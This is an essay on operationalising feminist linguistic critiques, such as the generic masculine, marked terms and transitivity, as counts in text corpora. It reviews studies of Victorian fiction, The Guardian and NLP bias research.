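# Measuring Gender Bias in Text Corpora with Feminist Linguistics

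## What feminist linguists claimed about language, and what a computer can count

Feminist linguistics studies how language reflects and helps maintain the unequal positions of women and men. It developed alongside the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Early feminist linguists mostly worked by reading and collecting examples, such as "he" for a person of either sex, "lady doctor" for a doctor, and insults for women that have no male counterpart. More recently, computing researchers have tried to turn the same complaints into features that software can count in a corpus, a collection of texts gathered for analysis. A corpus may be a library's Victorian novels, ten years of a newspaper, or the billions of words a company uses to train an AI model.

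Researchers cannot directly observe the passivity of women in a newspaper's portrayal of them. Social scientists call such an idea a construct, and they call the rule for turning it into something countable its operationalisation. One rule might be to calculate the share of sentences in which a woman does something to somebody else. The measure is valid if it captures the construct. Validity is hard to judge here, partly because feminist linguists did not write with counting in mind, and partly because their theory changed between the 1970s and the 2000s in ways that mostly make counting harder.

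### Four complaints about English

The generic masculine is a masculine form, such as "he" or "mankind", that stands for people of any gender. In "When a student comes into the room, he should pick up a handout", the student may be a woman, and generations of grammar books held that "he" covers her. Feminists replied that the form is not really neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* (2004) gives a test from the philosophers Janice Moulton and Adele Mercier. If "man" meant "human being", "Man breastfeeds his young" would sound like an ordinary fact about a mammal, but it sounds like a mistake. Spender, in *Man Made Language*, tried the same test with activities done mostly by one sex. "Man plays football" sounds normal, while a sentence in which man does forty hours of housework a week sounds odd. Experiments with readers also suggest that "he"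 and "man" bring males to mind first, though these experiments have had their critics.

The complaint about pronouns is part of a broader one about androcentrism, which means treating men as the standard human being and women as a special case. Moulton compared "man" to a brand name, such as Hoover, that has become the word for every product of its type, which implies that the brand is the norm. Laurence Horn and Steven Kleinedler pointed out that "man" developed in the opposite direction, since "mann" first meant a person of either sex and only later came to mean a male. They still agreed that the modern usage perpetuates the idea of men as the norm, so their correction weakens Moulton's analogy more than her conclusion.

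Spender looked for direct evidence that men had put the bias into language. She found only circumstantial evidence for the meanings of words, but she found explicit rulings on grammar. In 1553 Thomas Wilson held that it was more natural to put the man first, as in "husband and wife". In 1646 Joshua Poole added that the male gender was the "worthier" one. Rule 21 of the 88 in John Kirkby's 1746 grammar was that the male gender was "more comprehensive" than the female. Ordinary speakers went on using "they" for a person of unknown sex. Nineteenth-century grammarians campaigned against this usage, and an 1850 Act of Parliament established that "he" stood for "she" in law.

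One of her examples, taken from the linguist Muriel Schulz, shows why the generic masculine is hard to count. A lecturer on "The Images of Man" asked whether Man sees himself as a salesman, a doctor or a dentist. So far he could have meant everybody. He then turned to what the Kinsey reports on the sexual activities of the American male must do to Man's self-image, which showed that he had meant only men all along. A program that counts the word "man" does not distinguish between these two meanings.

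In "A lady doctor came to see him", the word "lady" implies that a plain "doctor" would have been a man. Expressions that add gender to a role in this way, such as "lady doctor", "female lawyer" and "manageress", are marked terms. Jones (2021), in *Words and women*, a blog post on the book of that name by Casey Miller and Kate Swift, quotes their description of the contrast between "actor" and "actress" as "the difference between the standard and a deviation". Knutson, in *Challenging the Masculine Generic*, explains that the masculine is the unmarked grammatical form and the feminine the marked one, so the opposition is best described as plus or minus female, with "actress" meaning "actor" plus "female".

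According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, marked terms such as "lady doctor" and "manageress" draw attention to women, specifically women in positions of authority. Most feminists who write about language still object to these terms because they imply that a doctor or a manager is a man unless otherwise specified. Measuring bias with a single number can therefore mislead. Writers who use "he" for everyone leave few visible women in a corpus and writers who often use terms like "lady doctor" leave more, but the critics object to both habits.

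"He's a professional" is about competence, while "she's a professional" is far more likely to suggest sex work. In a 1975 essay, "The Semantic Derogation of Woman", Schulz used the term "semantic derogation" for the tendency of words for women to acquire negative or sexual meanings over time. hellog (2014), a Japanese blog on the history of English, reviews her evidence. "Queen" has a disreputable relative in "quean", a loose woman, but "king" has no such association. "Mother", "sister", "aunt" and "niece" have all had debased senses at some time, unlike "father", "brother", "uncle" and "nephew". "Footman", "yeoman" and "squire" stayed respectable, while "abbess", "hussy" and "needlewoman" came to be associated with prostitution. According to Cambridge University Press' *Sluts, Bitches, and Battle-axes*, "hussy" began as "husewif", a housewife or mistress of a household, "wench" once meant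 simply a girl, and "tart" was short for "sweetheart".

Lists like these show that words for women can acquire negative meanings. They do not show how often this happens, because a scholar who looks for such words will find them, and some words for men also acquired negative meanings ("knave" once meant a boy). A large corpus of dated texts could in principle be used to compare the rates for women and men.

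Schulz attributed the decline of words for women to men's prejudice, the prejudice to fear, and the fear to sexual insecurity, which hellog found an alarming turn for a question about word history. German linguists have disputed the cause of a similar change in their own language. Sökefeld's *Höflichkeit von Personenbezeichnungen in historischen Wörterbüchern und die Pejorisierung von Frauenbezeichnungen* sets out the two positions. Keller argued that speakers, out of politeness, used the grander word for a woman so often that it stopped being grand. Nübling argued that the words lost status because society held women in low regard. Both accounts predict that a word will lose status, so measuring the decline can't show which is right. Sökefeld looks for other evidence, such as whether the example sentences in old dictionaries are more negative about women than about men.

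The feminist complaint about a sentence like "He took her by the arm and led her to the car" concerns its roles, not its vocabulary, because he acts and she is what he acts on. Linguists call the participant who performs an action the agent and the one it is done to the patient, whatever the grammar of the sentence. The method for studying such roles came from M. A. K. Halliday, who treated grammar as a set of options from which speakers choose. He called this part of grammar transitivity, which Simpson, Mayr and Statham gloss as "who does what to whom, and how". An analyst records, for each clause in a text, who acts, who or what is acted on, and what kind of process the verb describes. Halliday applied this method in 1971 to three passages of William Golding's novel *The Inheritors*. As Nguyen (2018) recounts, he showed that the pattern of roles conveys how little the main characters know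 and how vulnerable they are.

Feminists adopted the method. Deirdre Burton applied it in 1982 to a passage of Sylvia Plath's *The Bell Jar* and found that Plath's "disenabling syntactic structures" cast the narrator as a "helpless victim" (quoted in Swift 2017, *A Stylistic Analysis of Transitivity Processes and their Effects*). Mills, a linguist at Sheffield Hallam University, made the analysis part of a general method in *Feminist Stylistics* (1995), which works up from words to phrases and sentences and then to discourse. Of the four complaints, this one looks the most like a ready-made counting procedure, because the analyst is already filling in a table. But Mills (2012), in *Transitivity analysis*, warns that it is difficult to attach straightforward meanings to sets of language items. A program that adds up agents across a million sentences can't judge what each clause is doing, the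 way Burton could with a single passage.

### From words to contexts

Lakoff's 1973 article *Language and woman's place* opened much of this debate. She argued that women's marginal position is visible both in how society expects them to speak and in how others speak about them. (The "professional" pair comes from her later book.) For a time, much of the attention went to the first half of that argument, and researchers asked whether women hedge more than men or add more tag questions, such as "isn't it?", to their statements. Measures of bias in corpora mostly concern the second half, how others speak about women.

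Dale Spender went further in the 1980s, writing that "males, as the dominant group, have produced language, thought and reality." She relied on the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that the language people speak determines how they see the world. If men made the categories of language, and those categories limit thought, then women have to think within limits set by men.

Few later scholars accepted all of this. Maria Black and Rosalind Coward, who reviewed the book in 1981, objected that it gave words too much power over thought. They thought the problem was particular ways of talking about women and men, and that the language system itself was not male. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out further objections, several of which it credits to the linguist Deborah Cameron. One is that words such as "piano" and "isotope" have no obvious male bias. Another is that men have controlled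 dictionaries, usage guides and laws, but this falls far short of controlling a language. A third is that if men's words governed thought, feminists could hardly have noticed the problem and described it in English. Spender's own history supports her critics, since by her account most people ignored Kirkby's rule in his lifetime and singular "they" survived two centuries of official disapproval.

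A weaker position survives, that some words and usages carry a bias and make some things harder to say. It suits corpus research better than Spender's did because a corpus records what people wrote. A count can therefore be evidence about usage, but not about what readers were able to think.

Cameron also argued against assuming that a linguistic form has a fixed meaning. In the 1970s, tag questions were seen as a sign of weakness. Cameron and two colleagues showed in 1988 that tags have several functions. "You'll be home by six, won't you?", for example, can be a plea, a kindness or a threat. The title of her 1998 article, "Is there any ketchup, Vera?", contains no sexist words, but it can be an order if a husband says it to his wife at dinner. When a form has several functions, its frequency doesn't measure how often it serves any one of them.

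The philosopher Judith Butler questioned the categories "woman" and "man" themselves. In Butler's theory of performativity, people produce gender through repeated acts, including speech, and the same act can count differently in another place or period. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, summarise this as the view that "gender is what one does rather than what one is". They add that a large corpus pools the language of many people, so it reflects how the categories are made rather than how any one person performs gender. Yet their survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology found that nearly all assume two fixed genders.

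In *Third Wave Feminist Linguistics and the Analysis of Sexism*, Mills calls the two periods Second Wave and Third Wave. Second Wave work, such as Lakoff's and Spender's, generalised about women, often from anecdotes and mostly with white middle-class women in mind. Third Wave work, influenced by Butler, looks at particular people in particular settings. One of Mills's examples is Joanna Thornborrow's analysis of a police interview with a woman who says she has been raped. A Second Wave analyst would say that the officers silence a victim. Thornborrow noticed that the woman fights back with questions and rebuttals, although the officers' version prevails in the end. Mills finds Thornborrow's description more accurate but less useful, because it gives no obvious ground for demanding that the police change how they interview.

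Mills is best known for distinguishing overt from indirect sexism, which she did at book length (Mills 2008). In her account, overt sexism is unambiguous, while indirect sexism depends on how people interpret an utterance and works through presupposition, irony and humour. One of her examples is the question "So have you women finished gossiping?", which presupposes that the women were gossiping and assumes that women's talk is trivial. Anyone who answers yes or no leaves both assumptions unchallenged. In another example, a speaker pauses slightly before calling a woman "chairperson" in an ironic tone, which turns the approved, gender-neutral word into an insult.

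The older theory is easier to count because it located sexism in forms that a program can search for from a list, such as "mankind", "lady doctor" and the generic "he". Indirect sexism cannot be listed this way. The word "chairperson" is spelled the same whether the speaker means it or mocks it, and a transcript usually omits the pause and the tone. The presupposition about gossip is not in the text at all; a reader has to supply it. More information about the setting would not settle every case either, since Mills holds that sexism is an evaluation and that people will go on disagreeing about what deserves the name. It is also unclear when an analyst is measuring gender at all. Joan Swann, whom Mills quotes, asks how an analyst is supposed to tell whether a speaker is "doing gender, or another aspect of identity".

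Employers and publishers adopted guidelines against overtly sexist terms such as "chairman", and Mills thinks that this success drove sexism "underground". If she is right, a falling count of "chairman" could mean either that attitudes have improved or that people now express the same attitudes indirectly. Cameron remarked that campaigners had "politicised all the terms", so a writer who chooses "chairman" today may be making a point that a writer in 1950 was not.

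Mills still sees value in studying general patterns. She argues that some forms of sexism, such as the generic "he", are "sedimented" in the language, and that the Second Wave approach remains the right one for these. Following Swann, she even suggests some modified quantitative analysis alongside close studies of context. This is roughly the role that corpus methods can fill.

### One sentence, four tools

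The basic tools analyze only written words, so for a sentence such as "The female surgeon was praised," they don't account for the speaker, the listener or the tone of voice.

The simplest tool is a word count. A program counts how often each word appears, and researchers usually convert the counts into rates, such as occurrences per million words, because corpora differ in size. If a sentence's only reference to a woman is "the female surgeon", it adds one each to the counts for "female" and "surgeon" but nothing to those for "she", "her" or "woman". A researcher who measures the presence of women by counting pronouns will therefore miss her. Counting "female" would include her, but it would also include references to female animals.

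A collocation is a pair of words that occur together more often than chance predicts, so finding one requires counting across many sentences. Suppose a corpus of a million words contains "female" 500 times and "surgeon" 200 times. If the words were placed at random, "female surgeon" would occur about 500 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 times, so it would probably not appear at all. If it occurs 20 times, it is 200 times as common as chance predicts. Now suppose "male" also occurs 500 times, but "male surgeon" occurs only twice. Both pairs are more common than chance predicts, but writers specify that a surgeon is female ten times as often as they specify that one is male, which is the asymmetry we would expect if the complaint about marked terms is right. The counts don't show why writers do this. Some of the 20 occurrences, for example, may come from articles that criticise the phrase.

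Parsing is the automatic analysis of grammar. A parser labels "female" as a modifier of "surgeon", and "surgeon" as the subject of the passive verb "was praised". With those labels, a program can collect every adjective that writers attach to women, or every verb that has a woman as its subject. Here the surgeon is the grammatical subject but also the patient, the person acted on, and the sentence does not name who praised her. A count of subjects would group her with a woman who performs an operation. A count of patients would separate the two, but a researcher who read it as a measure of victimhood would wrongly count her as a victim, since she was praised.

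A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software learns it from the words that occur nearby, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (Leavy, Meaney and colleagues, 2020) used lists of 100 numbers to look for gendered associations. The sentence "The female surgeon was praised" would shift the list for "surgeon" very slightly, but that list blends every use of the word in the corpus, so nobody could tell from it who praised the surgeon or whether the writer meant it.

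## A first full attempt on Victorian novels and The Guardian

Early attempts to remove gender bias from AI models mostly began after training. Researchers built a word embedding, found stereotyped associations in it, and adjusted its numbers to weaken those associations. Leavy, a researcher at University College Dublin, objected in the three-page 2018 paper *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that this work largely ignored decades of research on gender and language. Leavy wanted to check the training text first, looking for the kinds of bias that feminist linguists had identified.

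The list had five headings: how a text names women and men, who comes first when it pairs them, how it describes them, what metaphors it uses for them, and how often women appear. Linguists had already counted some of these things by hand or with simple software. In a study of British, American and New Zealand English, "girl" was three times as likely as "boy" to refer to an adult. In a study of 3.5 million British newspaper articles, 49% of the top stories mentioned men and 18% mentioned women. Leavy thought a simple quota for gender balance in training data might remove much of the bias.

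Two years later, Leavy and colleagues built working measures and applied them to 16,426 digitised volumes of 19th-century fiction from the British Library and every article that The Guardian, a British newspaper, published online from 2009 to 2018. They chose the fiction as a trial run because scholars have documented its gender stereotypes so thoroughly that a working measure should find them. The digitised text contains scanning errors. When Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2023), in *Curatr*, used an embedding of the same library collection to find words similar to "migrant" and "alien", one suggestion was "doavn trodden", a misreading of "down trodden".

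Metaphor, which is hard to detect automatically, dropped off the list. The five features of the 2020 study were:

- The presence of women. The team calculated the female share of all gendered pronouns.
- Gender-specific terms, such as "career woman", that have no common male equivalent.
- Premodified terms, such as "female lawyer". The team extracted the words that "male" and "female" modify and sorted them into occupations, characteristics and parts of the body.
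- Androcentric terms and misuse of gender neutrals. The team looked for words such as "mankind" and "statesman", and for alternatives such as "chairperson".
- Negative or stereotypical associations. The team used word embeddings to measure how close words for women and men are to words on four themes: emotion, family, action and vice.

In practice the second feature merged into the third, because the results cover only phrases with "male" or "female". The team also added a sixth measure, the order of pairs such as "husband and wife", which they extracted with hand-written rules.

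The theme words came from the General Inquirer, a dictionary that social scientists began compiling by hand in the 1960s. It has about 11,800 entries in 182 categories, according to sentibank's online guide, *General Inquirer*. The team compared a theme word with "women" or "men" by calculating the cosine similarity of the two words' lists of numbers. For lists *a* and *b*, this is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a·b* is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers and |*a*|, the length of *a*, is the square root of *a·a*. The result is close to 1 if the two words occur near much the same words and close to 0 if the words near them have little in common.

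The main percentages were as follows.

| | 19th-century fiction | The Guardian, 2009 | The Guardian, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female share of gendered pronouns | higher than in The Guardian | 20% | 30% |
| "Female" as a share of "female" plus "male" | 71% | 56% | 60% |
| Man named first in pairs | 87% | 78% | 74% |
| Husband named before wife | not reported separately | 84% | 87% |

(The 71% follows from the finding that "female" was 2.5 times as common as "male" in the fiction.)

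The results for pairs fit expectations best. Men came first less often in the newspaper than in the novels, and less often in 2018 than in 2009. The exception was husbands and wives, which Leavy and colleagues took as a sign that marriage is the concept most closely tied to power. Their word list covered husbands, wives, sons, daughters, boys, girls, men and women. It left out "ladies and gentlemen" and "mum and dad", two familiar pairs that put the woman first, so the 74% holds only for the pairs they chose.

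They gave no rates for androcentric terms, but reported that such terms were commonplace in the fiction and still surprisingly frequent later, while "chairperson" and "statesperson" hardly occurred. About 30% of British MPs were women, so they concluded that the role of statesman "remains conceptually male". The near-absence of "statesperson" is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a writer avoiding "statesman" can just write "politician" or "leader".

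### More women, stronger stereotypes

The Guardian looks more biased than Victorian fiction when bias is measured by pronoun share. Leavy and colleagues didn't believe this, and concluded that researchers need to analyze meaning as well as volume of coverage. They had also expected more women in the novels. A newspaper reports on governments, companies and sports teams, and men ran or played in most of these, while many Victorian novels are about courtship and families.

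Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, found the same split between presence and stereotyping within a single genre, fiction. They used software to collect the words that describe each character in 104,000 works, such as the character's actions, adjectives and possessions. The share of this description that went to women fell from the middle of the 19th century until the 1960s and recovered from about 1970. It fell partly because women wrote roughly half of fiction titles in 1850 but only a quarter in 1950, and women get only a quarter to a third of the description in books by men.

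To measure stereotyping, they trained a model to predict whether a character was a woman or a man from about 54 words of description, leaving out giveaways such as "wife" and "boyhood". The model was right about 76% of the time for characters from the mid-19th century and about 66% for those from the early 21st, compared with 50% for random guessing. So although Victorian novelists gave women more room than their successors did for a century, they also described them in more distinctively feminine terms, which a pronoun count would not show.

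A recent study of AI training data also complicates the idea of a quota. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined the 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune its language model OLMo 3. Female nouns and pronouns outnumber male ones by 7.7%, so a quota would have to be for men. Yet when an automatic classifier labelled the gender of people in 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out predominantly male. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many jobs that men dominate in the United States.

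When asked to write about a worker of unstated gender, the fine-tuned model was more likely than the original model to make the worker a woman, with odds 2.3 times as high. Neither count would have predicted this, and Gadhia and colleagues judged the surplus of female words too small to account for it.

### When articles about sexism raise the score

The second result that went against the measures concerned marked terms. If "female" marks an exception that writers feel they have to name, its share of these terms should fall as equality advances. It fell from 71% in the fiction to 56% in The Guardian of 2009, but rose again to 60% by 2018. The number of different occupational terms that "female" modified also grew, from 28 in the novels, including "warrior", "philosopher" and "highwayman", to 263 in The Guardian of 2018. In the novels, "male" modified only "servant", "domestic" and "attendant".

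Leavy and colleagues suggested that the newspaper was publishing more articles about inequality at work, in which phrases like "female directors" are hard to avoid. They thought it had probably not become more sexist. Changes in the phrases for men fit this explanation. In 2009 writers mostly specified that someone was male in occupations that women shared or dominated, such as nursing. By 2018 they also wrote about male doctors, footballers and executives, whom they would not need to identify as male unless gender was the topic.

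The characteristics associated with each gender also changed. In the novels, women were associated with "loveliness", "weakness" and "modesty". In the 2018 newspaper, women were associated with "solidarity" and "objectification", and men with "entitlement" and "supremacy". The newspaper also linked women with "hysteria" and "fragility", which the team thought might come from articles criticizing those stereotypes. An embedding doesn't distinguish criticism from endorsement, since a sentence calling female hysteria a myth still puts "female" next to "hysteria". Criticizing a stereotype can therefore raise a corpus's bias score.

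Whether that makes the score wrong depends on its purpose. It would be unfair as a judgment of The Guardian's writers, but could still be right as a warning about what a model might learn. Leavy and colleagues argued that a machine learning system might pick up the association from the criticism and perpetuate it, though they did not train a system to test this.

Criticism can also push a score down. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each article in 20 years of The New York Times contributed to a common measure of bias, which rises if words for science are closer to male words than words for the arts are. The article that lowered it the second most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", a report on unequal pay and recognition. It describes a bad situation for women, but it puts women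 and astronomy in the same sentences. An article about hysteria and an article about astronomers may share the same politics and still move their scores in opposite directions, depending on which words they bring together. None of these measures includes the test for use and mention needed to tell the two cases apart.

As a fix, Leavy and colleagues proposed counting the occupations that writers mark equally often for women and men, reasoning that neither gender is then the default. At one point they call a higher rate of such terms an indicator of bias, but they presumably mean an indicator of its absence. In their data, these occupations, such as "writer" and "journalist", remained a small proportion of the marked ones.

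The repair deals well with some articles about inequality. A sentence comparing the pay of male and female presenters adds one to each side, so the two cancel out. But a sentence about there being too few female directors adds to only one side. A bigger problem is that equal counts can come from unequal rates of marking. Suppose a newspaper mentions 8,000 male directors and 2,000 female ones, and prints "male director" and "female director" 40 times each. The proposed rule would treat the role as equally marked, even though writers marked 0.5% of the men and 2% of the women. This is the asymmetry that feminist linguists originally complained about. Also, a newspaper that never marked anybody's gender would have no equally marked occupations, so it would get the worst possible score.

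Counting unique terms creates a separate problem, because their number grows with the size of the corpus. Suppose the phrase "female jockey" occurs at random, on average once in every 50 million words. A corpus of 50 million words then has a 63% chance of containing it (1 − 1/*e*), and a corpus three times as large has a 95% chance (1 − 1/*e*³), even though writers use the phrase at the same rate in both. The same applies to every other rare phrase, so the larger corpus will have a longer list of unique terms.

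Corpus size probably doesn't explain why the list from the novels is much shorter than the one from The Guardian. At 50,000 words a volume, the fiction would total more than 800 million words, surely far more than one year of the newspaper. The comparison between 2009 and 2018 is less secure. The number of body-related terms that "male" modifies rose from 10 to 33, and the number for "female" from 14 to 39. More discussion of gender or simply more articles could have caused these increases, and Leavy and colleagues did not report how many words the newspaper published each year. Rates per million words, or samples of equal size, would have helped to settle the question. The rise in the share of "female" from 56% to 60% is sounder evidence, because a larger corpus does not by itself increase a ratio.

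### Emotional women and active men

In the Victorian novels, "women" had an average similarity of 0.101 to emotion words and "men" 0.056. In The Guardian the figures were 0.078 and 0.089, so the gap had slightly reversed. Other research gives the Victorian result good support. Underwood and colleagues found that 19th-century novelists used "heart", "tears", "sighs", "mind" and "spirits" more for women. They also used "felt" more for women, but that difference shrank over the following century. Since Underwood and colleagues compared novels with novels, the narrowing can't be entirely due to the difference between fiction and news.

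The small male lead in The Guardian, 0.011, deserves less weight because it could easily be noise. The study reports no margin of error, and training an embedding involves chance. Brunet and colleagues warn that similarities between small sets of words can differ considerably between two embeddings of the same corpus.

The action theme was meant to test the claim that writers portray men as active and women as passive. In the novels, the action words closest to men included "leader", "warrior", "fighter" and "commander". Those closest to women included "love", "flirt", "adore", "idolize" and "pretend". Leavy and colleagues took this as support for the claim. But a woman who flirts or adores is doing something, and she is the grammatical subject of an active verb, even if "passive" can also mean weak or submissive. All of these words also came from a list of action terms. The test did not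 use the General Inquirer's separate category for passive words, so it can show only that women and men are associated with different kinds of action. That result is still interesting, since the men's words are about command and combat and the women's are mostly about attachment.

Closeness also doesn't show who does what. "Flirt" would end up near "women" if novelists wrote about women flirting, about men flirting with women, or about mothers warning their daughters not to flirt. The dictionary adds some confusion because it labels words out of context. The Guardian's action words for women in 2009 include "skin", which is an action only when somebody skins something, and "groom", which could mean a man at a wedding or what a predator does to a child. Seven of the 20 words on that list, including "groom", "nurse" and "murder", are also on the men's list for the same year.

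The vice theme has the most serious fault. It covers both moral disapproval and misfortune, so it can't separate people who do wrong from people who are harmed. In the fiction, the women's words were about silliness and moral failings. In the 2018 newspaper, they included "discrimination", "abuse", "trauma" and "assault", while the men's included "drunk", "selfish", "arrogant" and "idiot". If anything, this reverses the Victorian pattern, since the women's words are mostly about harm they suffered and the men's are mostly about their faults. An average score for vice would treat both lists as the same kind of association.

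These problems arise partly because an embedding combines every use of a word, so "woman" has the same representation whether she reports an assault or commits one. Some later newspaper research analyzes each person separately instead. *taz2024full* (2025) uses software to do this for the German daily taz from 1980 to 2024, looking for signs of discrimination in how articles treat each individual they mention. The analysis demonstrates what the corpus can support and is not an exhaustive study of bias.

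## Stating a critique as a claim that counts could contradict

When the share of marked terms referring to women rose in The Guardian between 2009 and 2018, Leavy and colleagues put the rise down to more articles about inequality. They may well be right. But they would presumably have taken a fall as a sign of progress, so it is hard to name a result that would have counted against their measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by committing themselves before they count. Take the complaint that a newspaper treats politics as men's business. To test it, a researcher has to settle five things:

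- The construct, which here is the idea that politics belongs to men.
- The unit, which is whatever adds one to the count. It could be a mention of a politician, a different politician, or a whole article.
- The comparison group, such as male politicians in the same newspaper and the same year.
- The baseline, which is the figure to expect if the complaint is false.
- The contrary result, which is the finding that would make the researcher give up the complaint, or at least this version of it.

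The comparison group is easily confused with the baseline. Comparing women with men produces a figure, such as women receiving 30% of mentions, and the baseline is the figure to compare that with.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

A hypothetical newspaper mentions politicians 10,000 times in a year, and 3,000 of those mentions are of women. Women hold 40% of the seats in parliament and 25% of the posts in the cabinet. Twenty years earlier, women had 20% of the mentions and 20% of the seats.

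| Baseline | Expected share | Verdict on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Parity between women and men | 50% | Far too few women |
| Members of parliament | 40% | Too few women |
| Cabinet ministers | 25% | More women than expected |
| The same newspaper 20 years earlier | 20% | Improvement |

Each baseline tests a different complaint, so none of these verdicts is a mistake. A newspaper that gave every member of parliament equal attention would reach only 40%, so it would fail the parity test through no choice of its own. Someone who insists on parity is therefore criticising the country as well as the newspaper. The cabinet baseline tests the narrower complaint that journalists pass over powerful women. But it takes the cabinet's makeup as given, so a prime minister who appoints few women also lowers the standard the newspaper must meet.

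The improvement over 20 years may also hide a decline. If all the politicians mentioned sit in parliament, the average woman there used to get as much coverage as the average man and now gets about 64% as much, because women's share of the seats has grown faster than their share of the mentions.

The result also depends on the unit counted, because one person can account for many of the mentions. Suppose the prime minister is a woman and accounts for 1,500 of the 3,000 mentions of women. Without her, women's share falls to 1,500 out of 8,500, or 18%, which is below all four baselines.

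Language technology researchers rarely use the real population as a baseline. Of the 176 papers on gender bias that Devinney and colleagues read, only three compared the representation of people in a system or text against real-world statistics.

### Four meanings of "passive"

The complaint that women are portrayed as passive is harder to test, because "passive" has at least four meanings that a researcher might count. It can refer to the passive voice, a verb form such as "was pushed", or to being the patient of an action, the person it is done to. It can also refer to low-agency verbs, such as "wait", which imply that the person doing them has little drive or control. Finally, it can mean that a character has no influence on events, so the story would turn out the same whatever she did.

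These are the scores for the woman in each of four sentences. "Not rated" means that the verb describes someone else's drive, such as that of the voters or the person who pushed her.

| Sentence | Passive voice? | Patient? | Low-agency verb? | No influence on events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was elected president | Yes | Yes | Not rated | No |
| She waited for the prince | No | No | Yes | Probably |
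| She was pushed | Yes | Yes | Not rated | Unclear |
| She adored him | No | No | Probably | Unclear |

One researcher who counts passive verbs and another who counts low-agency verbs would both find that the woman is passive in half of the sentences, but no sentence would be in both counts. They might wrongly think that they had confirmed each other's result.

In this table, the woman is the patient exactly when the verb is passive, but only because she is always the grammatical subject. When she isn't the subject, she can be the patient of an active verb, as in "The prince pushed her", or the agent of a passive one, as in "The treaty was signed by her".

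The grammatical measures do worst on the president. Both count her as passive, yet she has more power than anyone else in the table and probably campaigned for months to get it. The woman waiting for the prince is much closer to what critics of fairy tales have in mind, but neither grammatical measure counts her as passive. Influence on events comes nearest to the original complaint, but judging it usually requires knowing more of the plot than a single sentence gives. The woman who was pushed may later have the man arrested, and the one who adored him may poison his wife.

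The literary theorist Stanley Fish argued that there is always a gap between the linguistic feature an analyst finds and the meaning the analyst gives it. Peter Barry illustrates this gap in a textbook passage quoted in a reader's comment on Underwood's *Measurement and modeling* (2013), a blog post about counting in literary studies. Analysts sometimes call a text evasive because it contains many passives. Barry asks how they can know this, and whether he was being evasive when he used passives in his previous paragraph.

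When measures of one idea disagree, the idea itself may be flawed. In *Operationalizing*, the literary scholar Moretti describes operationalising as "building a bridge from concepts to measurement, and then to the world", and applies this to the protagonist. In Racine's play *Phèdre*, Phaedra speaks 29% of the words, more than anyone else, but her husband Theseus is more central if one counts a character's links to other characters. Moretti thinks that having many links often goes with being close to power, and speaking many words with being in conflict with it. Rather than choose between the two measures, he replaces "protagonist" with the more general idea of centrality, of which a character like Macbeth, who comes first on both counts, is a special case.

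Underwood is less confident that concepts will survive such treatment. In his own work on genre, he found that critics use the word for several kinds of category, which he would have to map in several ways. He warns that some concepts may "dissolve in our hands", and he welcomes this if it leads to a richer vocabulary. "Passive" seems to be one such concept, and a researcher could drop the word and report four separate results.

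A testable version of one of them might be that, when one character acts on another in a given set of novels, the patient role makes up a larger share of women's roles than of men's. Suppose there are 500 such actions. Women are the agent in 160 and the patient in 240, while men are the agent in 340 and the patient in 260. Women are patients in 60% of their roles (240 of 400) and men in only 43% of theirs (260 of 600), which supports the claim even though men are patients more often in absolute terms. An equal or lower percentage for women would contradict it. This version leaves out waiting and adoring, and it would count a woman's election as president as something that happened to her.

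Few language technology researchers have tried anything like this. In the survey by Devinney and colleagues, only one of the 176 papers measured bias through the verbs that go with words for women and men, while 38 used job titles and 72 compared how accurately a system works for women and for men. The role analysis that feminist critics borrowed from Halliday hardly appears in these papers.

### What researchers mean by bias and gender

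Research on bias in AI systems often fails to connect the harm it describes to what it measures. For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing systems, all the papers they knew of up to May 2020. They recorded why each paper's authors thought the bias mattered and, separately, what the authors measured or tried to fix. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it stereotypes or demeans a group or fails to recognise that the group exists.

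Allocational harm was among the motives in 30 papers, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. For example, authors warned that stereotypes in a word embedding might affect the screening of job applicants, but measured only the stereotypes. The motive was vague or missing in 23 papers. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for the work, and many of these were concerned with system performance instead.

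Blodgett and colleagues excluded studies that use language software to measure bias in texts, such as novels or newspapers, so their percentages don't apply to corpus research. Corpus researchers can still make the same mistake of counting something other than what concerns them.

Devinney and colleagues asked what researchers mean by gender in such papers. They read 126 papers in a first round and a random sample of 50 more recent ones in a second. In 86 of the 176, the researchers never explained what they meant by gender, but a reader could work it out from their methods. In nine more, a reader could not work it out. The share of papers that considered only women and men fell from 94% in the first round (118 papers) to 82% in the second (41 papers). Most of the first-round papers came from Blodgett and colleagues' list, so this survey and theirs are not independent evidence about the field.

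The most recent survey, Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), covers 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues for AI research. Of these, 155 gave no working definition of bias. Of the 151 that discussed gender, 138 treated it as binary, although 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. Blodgett and colleagues had urged researchers to define bias explicitly, in a survey cited more than 1,400 times, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers whose definitions referred to that advice.

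The figure of 155 seems to conflict with that of Devinney and colleagues, who found only two papers that left bias undefined. The figures differ mostly because Devinney and colleagues accepted a measure of bias as a definition, while Ghosh and Wilson did not. Of their 155 papers, 61 gave only examples of bias and 94 gave only a mathematical measure.

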